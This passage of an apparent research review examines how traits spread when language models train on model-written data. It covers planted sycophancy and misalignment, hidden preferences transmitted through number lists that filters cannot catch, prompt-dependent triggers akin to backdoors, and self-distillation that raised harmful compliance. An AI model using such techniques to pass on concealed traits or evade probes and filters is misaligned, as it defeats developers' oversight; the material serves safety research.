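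Chance explains part of this pattern. Suppose half of a model's answers show a trait. In a sample of 30 answers, the share showing it typically differs from 50 percent by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000. A model trained on the small sample can therefore show the trait much more or less often than its teacher. The runs that returned to the original model's score also fit the theory that learners return to their own initial tendencies when each passes little evidence to the next.

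A second set of experiments used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which models write free-form documents instead of answers. This imitates what may happen as model-written text spreads across the internet and developers train new models on it. Each document continued a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager who won a science competition. Roe and colleagues ran 270 trials with four models and three traits, and found amplification in 12, or about 4 percent. Five of the 12 involved the bliss trait, five the NVIDIA bear trait and two misalignment. In the clearest cases of amplification, Qwen3-32B learned from 30 documents per round. Raising that number to 50 made the trait persist or fade instead of growing.

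However, a trait can grow under imitation. Roe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which political bias grew as GPT-2 trained repeatedly on articles it had written.

### Repeating the runs that grew

Roe and colleagues checked whether the growth was luck by repeating SFT settings they had already tested for growth, using new random seeds. (A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices and is unrelated to seed data.) In half of the repeats, they kept the earlier seed model and redid only the later rounds. In the other half, they also retrained the seed model.

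| Trait | Repeats that grew, same seed model | Repeats that grew, retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restart | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continual | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The growth of the lucky trait looks like chance, since it never recurred. But hopelessness grew in 36 of 60 repeats from the same seed models, far too often for noise in the judge to explain. Some seed models evidently write answers that make the next generation more hopeless than the seed models themselves.

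The single success among 170 retrained models partly reflects how often retraining failed to plant the trait, not just how rare such seed models are. The experimenters had used the fewest seed examples they found would push the seed model past set scores, and for hopelessness these numbers were close together. Fourteen examples took the score past 5, sixteen past 40 and eighteen past 80. Near such a steep threshold, a retrained model often didn't pick up the trait at all, so there was nothing to amplify. The repeats show that growth is hard to reproduce by accident, but not how often a successfully planted trait would grow.

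The document experiments were somewhat less sensitive to training settings. When Roe and colleagues varied the learning rate (how strongly each update changes the model) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update), the trait decayed in most runs, but in several it grew again.

### Preference training

The trait began to grow reliably when the experimenters switched from imitation to DPO and kept training the same model. They started with 100 pairs, each with a seed example as the preferred answer and an answer from the original Qwen3-4B as the rejected one. In every later round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. The experimenters labeled the answers by source alone, without comparing them.

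This pushes the model toward the trait in every round. If the latest model is slightly more superstitious than the original, the preferred answers are on average slightly more superstitious than the rejected ones, and DPO widens the gap between the two models. The next round starts from a more superstitious model and compares it with the same original.

Over these rounds, bliss grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. The lucky trait grew in most settings and reached an extreme in some runs. It also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back. According to Roe and colleagues, a trait should grow whenever the source of the rejected answers shows less of it than the source of the preferred ones.

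When each round instead restarted from the original model, the growth almost disappeared, even though the pairs still favoured the trait. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the original model scores 0 for the trait, the seed model scores 1, and one round of DPO moves a model by half the distance between the two sources of answers.

| | Seed model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
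| Continual training | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.6 |
| Restart | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

In continual training, each round adds to the effect of the earlier ones. After a restart, a single round has to rebuild the whole trait from 0, and here it only gets halfway. Stronger training within the round could get further. Roe and colleagues saw growth in only one restart setting, which combined a large dataset with a learning rate that stayed constant instead of falling during training. Even then, the score stopped rising after the second round.

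Continual training does not cause growth by itself either. Repeatedly training one model on its own documents, with no preferences involved, produced no amplification. For hopelessness under SFT, continual training gave the same erratic mix of growth and decay as restarts. The reliable growth required both a preference for the trait and a model that carried its changes into the next round.

### What real preference training has in common with this loop

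Roe and colleagues designed the DPO loop to represent users who consistently prefer the newest model's answers. Real users sometimes prefer the older answer, and they may turn against a trait once it becomes extreme. Developers also usually choose the preferred answer by its content. For example, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe repeated DPO in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, with a trained reward model labelling the preferred answer in each pair. In such a loop, a trait grows only if the reward model or the users favour it or something that tends to accompany it.

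*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states this condition for sycophancy, proving that optimising harder for a reward increases it when sycophantic answers are more common among the highest-reward answers than among the model's answers overall. If a model flatters the user in 20 percent of its answers, training will increase flattery when 30 percent of its top-rated answers are flattering and reduce it when only 10 percent are. Developers could check this before training. The experiment by Roe and colleagues was designed to meet the condition, so their results show how fast a trait can grow under constant pressure but not how often real preferences create that pressure.

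Researchers disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training, when a model first learns to predict text, and in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with preference training playing a secondary role. This finding concerns an ordinary sequence of training stages, so it doesn't show what many further rounds of preference training would do to a model that is already sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that optimisation amplified a mistake in a judge's scoring guide, but it tested only one small model and deliberately used guides that rewarded agreement.

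### Does growth make a model incoherent?

In many of the runs where a trait grew, the quality of the answers also collapsed. The lucky model that started from 24 seed examples ended up writing little except emojis associated with good luck. The judge gave it close to the maximum score for luckiness, but it was unusable as an assistant. Models with amplified hopelessness repeated apologies or echoed the question, and a misaligned document model wrote short, repetitive insults.

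Roe and colleagues call this trade-off a "natural deterrent" against amplification, because a developer who saw a chatbot answer in emojis would not release it or use it to train a successor. But their main illustration is five cases they selected, and the growth and the damage in the SFT and document cases may share a cause. Training on 30 strange answers can easily make a model both more extreme and less coherent. In that case, the damage would not show that a stronger trait necessarily harms a model.

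Their own results include exceptions. Sycophantic models settled into a formula of escalating praise but remained fluent, and they never advised against plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Under continual DPO, the judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high while the trait grew, although sentences became much shorter. The number of plausible continuations the model had at each word rose along with the lucky trait and fell only in the three runs where coherence collapsed, so the trait could grow without the model's output becoming uniform.

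A mild but harmful trait would probably reduce coherence even less. A chatbot might approve of stopping prescribed medication in 5 percent of its answers on the subject, and in 15 percent a few rounds later. Every answer could still be grammatical, relevant and well organised, so the coherence score need not fall. The share of dangerous answers would have tripled, but the change could still be too small to meet the amplification rule, which requires a rise of 15 points. If approving answers score 90 for the trait and the others score 10, the average rises only 8 points, from 14 to 22.

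Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, observed a large harmful change without a loss of general ability. They used self-distillation in which only the teacher saw a hint, a harmless remark such as the single word "Excellent". The student learned to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the hint, and the updated student then became the teacher. Training used 20 harmful requests that the original model had refused or answered safely.

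On a separate test of 440 unsafe requests, Qwen3-14B's compliance rose from 31 to 97 percent, while its scores for school mathematics and following instructions held steady. Broken, repetitive output appeared only with longer training, so a model can become unsafe well before it becomes incoherent. The 97 percent figure is close to a worst case, because the experimenters excluded models that produced too much broken text and then chose the checkpoint with the highest harm scores on other questions.

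No one planted harmful compliance in this experiment, so it does not directly test a seed flaw. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the remark slightly shifts the first words of an answer, and that each round adds to the shift. Their control experiments suggest that repetition matters, since compliance did not rise when they trained the model by ordinary SFT on the first teacher's safe answers, or when they kept the teacher fixed. In the DPO experiment, growth also depended on each round building on the last. The effect increased with model size up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size they tested.

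Social bias can also grow before quality falls, as it did in Proskurina and colleagues' experiment with biographies. Incoherence may therefore stop the most extreme traits from spreading, but to catch subtler ones, developers have to test for them directly.

### Does the starting point still matter after ten rounds?

The experiments with planted traits compare each generation with its own seed model. Researchers can also measure the influence of seed data by starting two chains from different data and checking whether they converge. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* reports such a comparison for the structure of language.

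One chain started from 50,000 passages of ordinary text. The other started from 50,000 artificial passages in which every past tense ended in "-ed" and every verb followed a fixed sentence pattern. In each of ten rounds, the latest model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the experimenters trained a fresh copy of LLaMA-2-7B on them. They ran each chain five times.

They then measured how closely similarity in meaning matched similarity in sentence structure. For instance, two sentences about one person handing something to another are similar in both ways if each names the giver, then the object, then the recipient. A higher score means that the two kinds of similarity match more consistently across a text.

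| Seed data | Start | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificially regular text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The gap between the chains shrank from 0.11 to 0.02. The five chains that started from ordinary text ended between 0.29 and 0.33, so the remaining gap is no larger than the spread among chains with the same seed. A second model, Mistral-7B, gave almost the same result.

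This fits the prediction that learners with the same leanings converge regardless of the seed data. But both chains also lost variety, and two texts can become alike because both are getting worse. Each passage continued a 50-token prompt, so similar prompts in the two chains could also have made their text more alike. The published comparison covers only this one property of the text, and a specific false statement in the seed data might last longer than a general pattern of grammar.

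The ordinary-text chain also produced mistakes that were not typical of its seed. The share of irregular verb forms fell by 43 percent over ten rounds, and models wrote sentences with "wringed", "swimmed" and "goed". Rare irregular verbs changed first, while "went" mostly lasted until the end. German and Turkish showed the same shift toward regular forms. The loop amplified the model's own tendency toward regular patterns, and cleaner seed data would not have prevented this. Rare sentence patterns disappeared much faster than common ones, so a rare seed flaw would tend to fade in such a loop unless it matched one of the model's existing tendencies.

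Filtering changed the outcome only when it selected passages by their content. In one version, a larger model scored the passages on how well a reader could answer questions about them, whether they contradicted themselves, and how well a summary preserved their meaning. After ten rounds, the match between meaning and structure was 0.48 when training used the highest-scoring 70 percent and 0.33 when it used a random 70 percent, which was about the same as with no filter. Filtering by score also slowed the spread of regular verb forms but did not stop it.

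This influence faded while the bliss trait lasted 20 rounds, but the two experiments tracked different things. Roe and colleagues planted a style so strong that almost any answer could show it, which gave each generation many consistent examples to copy. The grammar experiment measured a statistical pattern across a large and varied body of text, where individual sentences reveal much less about the pattern.

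### Small datasets, a model as judge and strong traits

Roe and colleagues used training sets that were tiny by industrial standards. Many runs used a few dozen answers per round and the larger ones up to 1,000, whereas the original Self-Instruct run produced more than 82,000 examples. More data made the traits steadier, which suggests that large loops would behave less erratically. But the experiments covered only two model families and tested single answers rather than long conversations. They also did not test the combinations of human text, generated text and filters that developers use.

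The questions and the judge add uncertainty too. Twelve questions cover only a small part of what a model might be asked. For NVIDIA bear, the questions and the judge tested for general caution, because the experimenters thought an opinion about one company was too narrow to last many rounds. A judge that always scores 5 points too high has little effect on comparisons between generations, but errors that change as the answers become stranger matter more. Such errors are likely when a model starts replying in emojis.

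The largest limitation of these experiments for studying small seed flaws is that every seed example showed the trait, usually in an extreme form. The *Dr. No* mistake, by contrast, affects only one of the 175 Self-Instruct tasks. The experiments cannot establish what happens to a flaw that rare, or to a trait that readers cannot see in the data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a hidden trait, which weakened over ten generations but did not disappear.

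The steep thresholds in the SFT runs suggest that a few flawed examples often leave no visible trace in the trained model. But in the bliss and lucky DPO experiments, the first models scored about the same as the original, and the traits became visible only in later rounds. A developer who tested the model right after training on the seed data would have missed them.

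## Experiments that pass a trait through data that never mention it

In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, almost every training example showed the planted trait, so a reader or a filter could have found it. *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 preprint by Cloud, Le and colleagues that *Nature* published in 2026, describes how a model can also pick up a trait from examples that show no trace of it. A developer could therefore delete every example that shows a seed flaw and still pass the flaw to the next generation.

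### An owl preference hidden in numbers

In the best-known experiment, the experimenters give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) saying that it loves owls. They then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. In a typical case from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the teacher receives 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and continues with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. A filter discards any answer containing anything but numbers in the requested format. The experimenters then train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names the owl more often than it did before.

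Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and when they trained the teacher to prefer owls rather than instructing it to. The effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's models, but in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, it appeared for only some animals.

### Why a shared starting model matters

The owl preference passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose the teacher and student start as identical copies, and a small training step gives the teacher a trait. If the student then takes a sufficiently small step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any data, that step cannot move it away from the teacher, as measured by the goal the teacher was trained on.

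A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. The model's liking for owls equals *a*, and the numbers it writes depend on the sum *a* + *b*. Both parameters start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Training on owl text raises the teacher's *a* to 1, which raises its sum to 1. A student trained to imitate only the numbers must bring its own sum to 1. Training adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the output, so it raises *a* and *b* equally, to 0.5 each. The student then has half of the teacher's liking for owls. If separate parameters controlled the numbers and the liking for owls, copying the numbers would not change the student's liking for owls.

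A loop in which a model trains on its own output always meets the condition of a shared start, whether it uses restarts or continual training. But the theorem guarantees no minimum amount of transfer and covers only small steps, so experiments are needed to find out how long a hidden trait survives in a real loop.

### Ten generations of an owl preference

Vo and colleagues followed a hidden trait through ten generations of models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 seed examples that always answered questions such as "What's on your mind?" with something about owls. This teacher then wrote 30,000 continuations of number lists. A filter kept only those made up of digits, spaces and punctuation, so the data passed to later models never included the word "owl". A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining lists and wrote new ones for the next copy.

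To measure the trait, the experimenters asked each generation 20 questions that required choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The table shows the results for three chains and a measurement of the models' internal state.

| | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
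| Internal shift, relative to the teacher's | 1 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.58 |

The trait lost almost half its strength in the first step and then about 10 percent per round, a copying factor of 0.9. The visible bliss trait that Roe and colleagues planted had a factor close to 1 when each generation trained on enough answers.

Only the first step switches the training data from owl text to numbers. The toy model suggests why this switch might weaken the trait. Its first student keeps only half of the teacher's preference, with *a* and *b* both at 0.5. When that student becomes the teacher, *a* and *b* still sum to 1, so the next student also ends at 0.5. In the toy model, the part of the trait that numbers cannot carry disappears in the first step, and the rest survives. Real chains keep losing some of the trait, perhaps because training is noisy and incomplete.

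### What the internal probe measures

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Vo and colleagues recorded the activations of the original model and of a teacher at the end of the same questions. The average difference between them gives the direction in which owl training shifted the model's activations. The probe measures how far each student has shifted in that direction. A value of 0.58 means the student shifted 58 percent as far as its teacher did. For each chain, the experimenters took the direction from the teachers of the other two chains, so that a chain's own teacher did not define the scale used to judge it.

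The two measurements can fall at different rates because an answer mentions an owl only if the model picks it over every other animal. Suppose, using figures invented to resemble the results, that the original model's odds of naming an owl are 1 to 10,000 and the teacher's full shift multiplies them by a million, so that the teacher names an owl in 99 percent of its answers. If the logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to the shift, 58 percent of the shift multiplies a student's odds by only about 3,000, and the student names an owl in 23 percent of its answers. A moderate loss inside the model can therefore produce a large loss in its behaviour.

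The gap widened when Vo and colleagues changed the system prompt. All the training had used Qwen's default prompt, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". With an empty prompt, the generation-ten students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, while the teachers still did so in 75 to 87 percent of theirs. Yet the probe gave a positive reading for the students on every question, at about 30 percent of its value under the default prompt. In the invented example, a shift that small would produce an owl about once in 1,000 answers, so 180 answers would probably contain none.

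Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found a similar dependence on the system prompt in single-round experiments. One student learned a preference for wolves under a ChatGPT system prompt. It mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers under that prompt, but in only 1 percent under Qwen's default prompt. In students trained under the Qwen prompt, most of the effect came from changes in how the model processes the word "Qwen". The prompt works much like a backdoor trigger, although no attacker planted it. A developer who tests a student under a different prompt from the one used in training could miss the trait.

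### Steering the original model

A positive probe reading does not prove that the shift is related to owls, so Vo and colleagues tried *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes. They took the average difference in activations between a generation-ten student and the original model, and added it to the original model's activations. Under the empty prompt, the steered model mentioned owls in 18.9 percent of its answers at the highest dose in the main results. Directions from two control chains whose students had not acquired the trait produced no mentions of owls at any dose in those results.

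This shows that the changes in a generation-ten student are enough to produce the trait even without the default prompt, but not that they are active in the student when the prompt is empty. Vo and colleagues measured the student's direction under the default prompt, and the highest dose was 93 percent as large as the model's typical activations at the steered layer. Under the empty prompt, the students' own shift along the teachers' direction was only about 13 percent of the typical activations at the layer where the probe measured it. They also did not test whether a student that never mentions owls can pass the preference on.

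The probe has limits as a safety test too. In a chain whose students never acquired the trait, it still read 15 to 18 percent of the teacher's value under the default prompt, and almost zero under the empty one. A small positive value is therefore weak evidence that a student has the trait. Building the probe also requires the teachers that carry the trait, and a developer looking for an unknown flaw would not know which models to compare.

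### The chain that died out

One of those failed chains shows that the outcome can depend on how much data passes the filter. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. The teacher with the lowest share mostly wrote text when asked for numbers, so only 444 of its 30,000 answers passed, and its students did not acquire the preference for owls.

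To test whether the small number of examples had prevented the transfer, the experimenters drew three sets of 444 lists from a teacher that had transmitted the trait successfully. Students trained on these sets mentioned owls in 3.9 percent of their answers, compared with 36.7 percent for a student trained on all of that teacher's lists and 2.5 percent for the original model. The shortage of data was therefore enough to stop the transfer. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that successful demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples.

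So the filter stopped the trait from spreading without detecting anything hidden in the numbers. A developer who generated more lists to make up the shortfall might have restored the transfer. Two other teachers, trained with larger add-on modules, wrote about owls in 83 and 72 percent of their number tasks. The filter removed most of their output, and their students showed almost none of the trait. A strong trait can therefore spread less when it makes the output easy to reject, much as extreme visible traits spread less when they made models incoherent.

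### Slow decay or a floor

Ten generations are too few to tell whether the owl preference would eventually vanish. Vo and colleagues fitted two curves to the share of answers that mentioned owls. One falls by 9 percent per generation towards zero, and the other levels off at 23 percent. At generation ten the curves are about three percentage points apart, which is roughly the chance error in a sample of 180 answers. By generation thirty, the first would be near 3 percent and the second would be at 23 percent.

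The second curve fits slightly better, but the ten points are not independent evidence because each generation learned from the one before. The probe readings also fell more and more slowly. If they kept following the same curve, they would still be at 0.51 of the teacher's value after thirty generations and 0.45 after a hundred, although that forecast extends the data by a factor of ten.

The chains may also not be typical. Vo and colleagues fixed one of the three random seeds in advance and chose the other two because most of those teachers' output passed the filter. Typical chains might lose the trait sooner, or never pick it up. The experiment also used only one strong trait, one model and a restart design. Visible traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues combined continual training with DPO, so a hidden trait might also behave differently under that setup.

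Hidden tendencies do not always weaken over several rounds. *On the Transfer of Output Diversity via Synthetic Data in Language Models* describes experiments in which lists of numbers carried a tendency towards more or less varied output. Light training preserved output variety across generations and even increased it slightly, while stronger training could make it collapse.

### Is subliminal learning an artifact of low-rank training?

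Vo and colleagues, like most researchers who study this effect in open models, used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). This method saves memory by leaving a model's original parameters fixed and training a small add-on. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of parameters, the adapted table is

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

where *B* is a table with only *r* columns, *A* is a table with only *r* rows, and α sets the strength of the change. The number *r* is called the rank. A table with 3,584 rows and columns has 12.8 million entries. At rank 8, LoRA trains 57,344 numbers instead, less than half a percent as many. Full fine-tuning changes all the original entries.

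Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank and found that transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks. The preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8, and the preference for owls at rank 64. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, so they concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. If they were right, it would pose little risk to developers who train all of a model's parameters.

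In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, but they saw this as a clue to the mechanism. In their account, the instruction to love owls has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed direction to the teacher's activations, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student can imitate those changes by learning a similar direction, which also changes its answers about animals. LoRA makes such a simple change easy to learn.

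The researchers tested the account by removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote its lists, which left the students with almost none of the preference. They also removed the learned direction from a trained student, and more than half of its preference disappeared. The account also predicts which traits can pass to a student. For four of the 16 animals, the direction never made the original Qwen model name the animal, and none of those four preferences reached a student.

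In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its bias by adding a trained direction to its activations, which worked better than an instruction. The bias then passed to the student under both full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found ineffective for transfer. It also passed in models where an instructed teacher had failed to transmit anything.

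Feng and colleagues returned to instructed teachers and found that Nief and colleagues had compared ranks using a single learning rate, although low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the trait most strongly. With 25,800 lists from a teacher instructed to love cats, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

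Students that went through the same 10,000 lists 40 times quickly memorised them, and at higher ranks they acquired much less of the preference than students that saw 25,800 different lists twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model with enough capacity can memorise a small dataset, but as the number of lists grows, adopting the teacher's underlying tendency becomes simpler than memorising them. They also found that penalties meant to keep a student close to the original model increased the transfer.

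These results show that subliminal learning does not need LoRA, although LoRA makes it much easier. They are compatible with the account by Blank and colleagues, since a model could learn a single direction in its activations through changes to many parameters. For developers, the effect of dataset size is more worrying than the dispute about rank, because large loops generate many different examples, and even full fine-tuning passed on the trait when the data had many different examples. However, every list in these tests came from a teacher with the trait, and Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer. A dataset with many sources might transfer the trait much less strongly.

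### Transfer between different models

Blank and colleagues attribute the failure of transfer between different models to how each represents concepts internally. The direction that represents "cat" in one model affects its choice of numbers in ways that are unrelated to "cat" in another. They found that directions from OLMo, another open model, made Qwen's number lists harder for OLMo to predict. However, Feng and colleagues observed weak transfer of this kind between different original models.

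Ordinary language crosses between models more easily. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, plant a trait by selecting examples from an existing preference dataset. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺, a rejected answer *y*⁻ and an instruction *s* such as "You really love owls", they compute

w = [log π(*y*⁺|*x*,*s*) − log π(*y*⁻|*x*,*s*)] − [log π(*y*⁺|*x*) − log π(*y*⁻|*x*)]

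where π is the probability that the teacher gives to an answer. Suppose the teacher finds the preferred answer twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction, and three times as likely with it. The score is then log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains a student on them with DPO. Each pair favours the trait only slightly, but thousands of them push in the same direction.

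In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), pairs selected in this way for sycophancy or misalignment increased the trait in every student model tested, including models other than the one that had scored the pairs. Random pairs from the same dataset did not increase it as much. So in a loop with a judge model, if a seed flaw slightly biased the judge, the judge's choices might pass that bias to a student even though no answer mentions it.

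The post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how favourable feelings towards Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Stalin passed between model families through generated text that looked normal. Feng and colleagues report that later work found faint traces of the preference in such text, and that human readers and judge models could often identify them. Some transfer between different models may therefore come from hints that a filter missed, rather than from the model-specific patterns in number lists.

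### What passes, and how much

A model can already express a simple trait, such as a favourite animal, when asked. Lecture notes from MIT accordingly describe subliminal effects as drawing out tendencies a model already has, rather than giving it new information. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found exceptions. They trained a teacher model to predict the output of a small, randomly generated neural network, a task no model could have seen before. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text partly learned the task. Its predictions explained 38 percent of the variation in the output, compared with 92 percent for the teacher's.

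In another experiment, a teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In both experiments, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible next tokens, which carry more information than the written text. In the neural network task, a student trained only on the text learned the format of the answers but not how to predict them. Self-Instruct and similar loops train on written text, so complex flaws may pass less easily through them. But a simpler skill did pass through text alone. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27 to 60 percent after it trained on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at the task.

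König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a harmful trait passes from a teacher model to a student in one round of training. They steered teachers to refuse fewer harmful requests, had them answer harmless prompts, and trained students on the answers. Their transfer ratio is the increase in the student's compliance with harmful requests divided by the increase in the teacher's.

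| Steering | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| Moderate | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Strong | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Strongest | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

Qwen's students became less safe at every level shown, while Llama's stayed close to normal until the teacher had lost nearly all its safety training. Suppose the Llama student with 33 percent compliance then became the teacher. If it passed on the trait no better than the steered teacher with 45 percent compliance, the next student would be almost back to normal. König and colleagues tested only one round and leave open whether the effect builds up over several.

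The share of a trait that survives one round poorly predicts how much survives a whole chain. In the owl experiment, the first student kept 55.6 percent of the teacher's behaviour. If each later generation had kept the same share of the one before, 0.3 percent would have remained at generation ten, but the measured figure was 21.1 percent.

A student can also pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals and cities, and measured how much the students' probability of naming each of 30 options rose. They averaged log(*p*_after/*p*_before) over ten questions, so an option that went from 1 to 2 percent gained as much as one that went from 10 to 20. A student whose teacher preferred emerald could gain a stronger preference for green than for emerald.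 In 678 of 900 cases, some other option gained more than the teacher's preferred one, and in 508 of those 678, an option from the same group, such as a similar colour, gained more.

A test that looks only for the original trait would miss a shift to a different one. If a preference for owls gradually became a preference for eagles, Vo and colleagues would have recorded it as decay, because they counted only mentions of owls. In 12 of 360 answers from generations five and ten, the students expressed a preference for a different species. There were no such answers among 960 from the original model, the teachers, the first students and the control chains.

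## Experiments on social and political bias over repeated rounds

Researchers invented the owl preference and the gloomy or superstitious personalities for their tests, but the original model and the seed data usually already contain some social and political biases. An experimenter can study how these biases change without planting them, but has to work out whether any growth comes from the seed data, the model or the repeated training.

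### Biographies of men and women

Proskurina and colleagues took their seed data from Bias in Bios, a collection of human-written biographies in 28 professions. They kept 27,752 biographies, with equal numbers from each profession, but did not balance men and women within a profession. In the collection's test biographies, about 91 percent of nurses are women and 85 percent of surgeons are men.

After training Qwen2.5-0.5B on these biographies, they ran five rounds of the restart and continual designs. In some runs, human-written openings made up nearly half of the average text, while in others the model wrote whole biographies.

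To measure bias, the experimenters gave each generation a human-written biography and two professions, such as nurse and physician, and recorded which one the model found more likely. The *equal-opportunity gap* for a profession is the percentage of men's biographies that the model recognises minus the percentage of women's. If it recognises 60 percent of male nurses and 90 percent of female nurses, the gap is −30 points. The overall gap is the root mean square over the 28 professions:

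gap = √( (1/28) · Σ (men recognised − women recognised)² )

Squaring the gaps keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling out. Three professions with gaps of −30, +10 and 0 have a plain average of about −7 but a root mean square of about 18. Squaring also gives large gaps more weight, so a few professions can dominate the result. After five rounds of continual training with human openings, attorneys, nurses and pastors accounted for 57 percent of the sum of squared gaps.

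| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual, human openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continual, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restart, human openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restart, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Continual, human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

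All 20 gaps measured after training on generated text are above the starting value, and all four from the control run on human text are below it. This is the paper's strongest evidence that training on generated text increased the bias.

The fall in the second row does not mean that the model became fair again, because a model that guesses recognises men and women equally badly and so has a gap close to zero. By the fifth round of that run, the model chose the right profession 72 percent of the time, down from 80 percent at the start. Guessing would give 50 percent. The gap for attorneys had dropped from 44 points to almost nothing, but the gap for nurses was still −29.

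Two other tests gave conflicting results. SOFA measures how much the likelihood of stereotyped statements varies with the group they mention, after adjusting for how likely the group's name is on its own. In continual training with human openings, the SOFA score doubled from 0.509 to 1.020. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of them stereotyped, and measures how often the model gives the stereotyped one a higher probability. In the same run, that rate rose from 57.8 to 61.3 percent after one round but fell to 55.6 percent by the fifth, the same as the original model's rate before any training on biographies.

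One reason is that the CrowS-Pairs percentage depends only on which sentence in each pair the model assigns a higher likelihood, not on the size of the difference. The average difference grew from 2.9 to 4.0 over the same rounds. A developer who looked only at the percentage would have concluded that the bias had faded.

### Does bias grow before the model degrades?

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general quality declines, which they call "fairness collapse". Part of their evidence is that perplexity kept improving, falling from 16.1 to 10.6 in the continual run with human openings. But perplexity on a model's own training text is weak evidence of quality, and it improved in the control run too.

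MMLU, the test of general knowledge, does not depend on the training text. It fell from 42 to 32 in the continual run with human openings and to 25 in the one with whole biographies. In the run with human openings, the gap grew most in round four, when MMLU had already dropped below 36. The main evidence for the claim about timing is therefore from round one, when the gap rose by 2.7 points and MMLU hardly changed.

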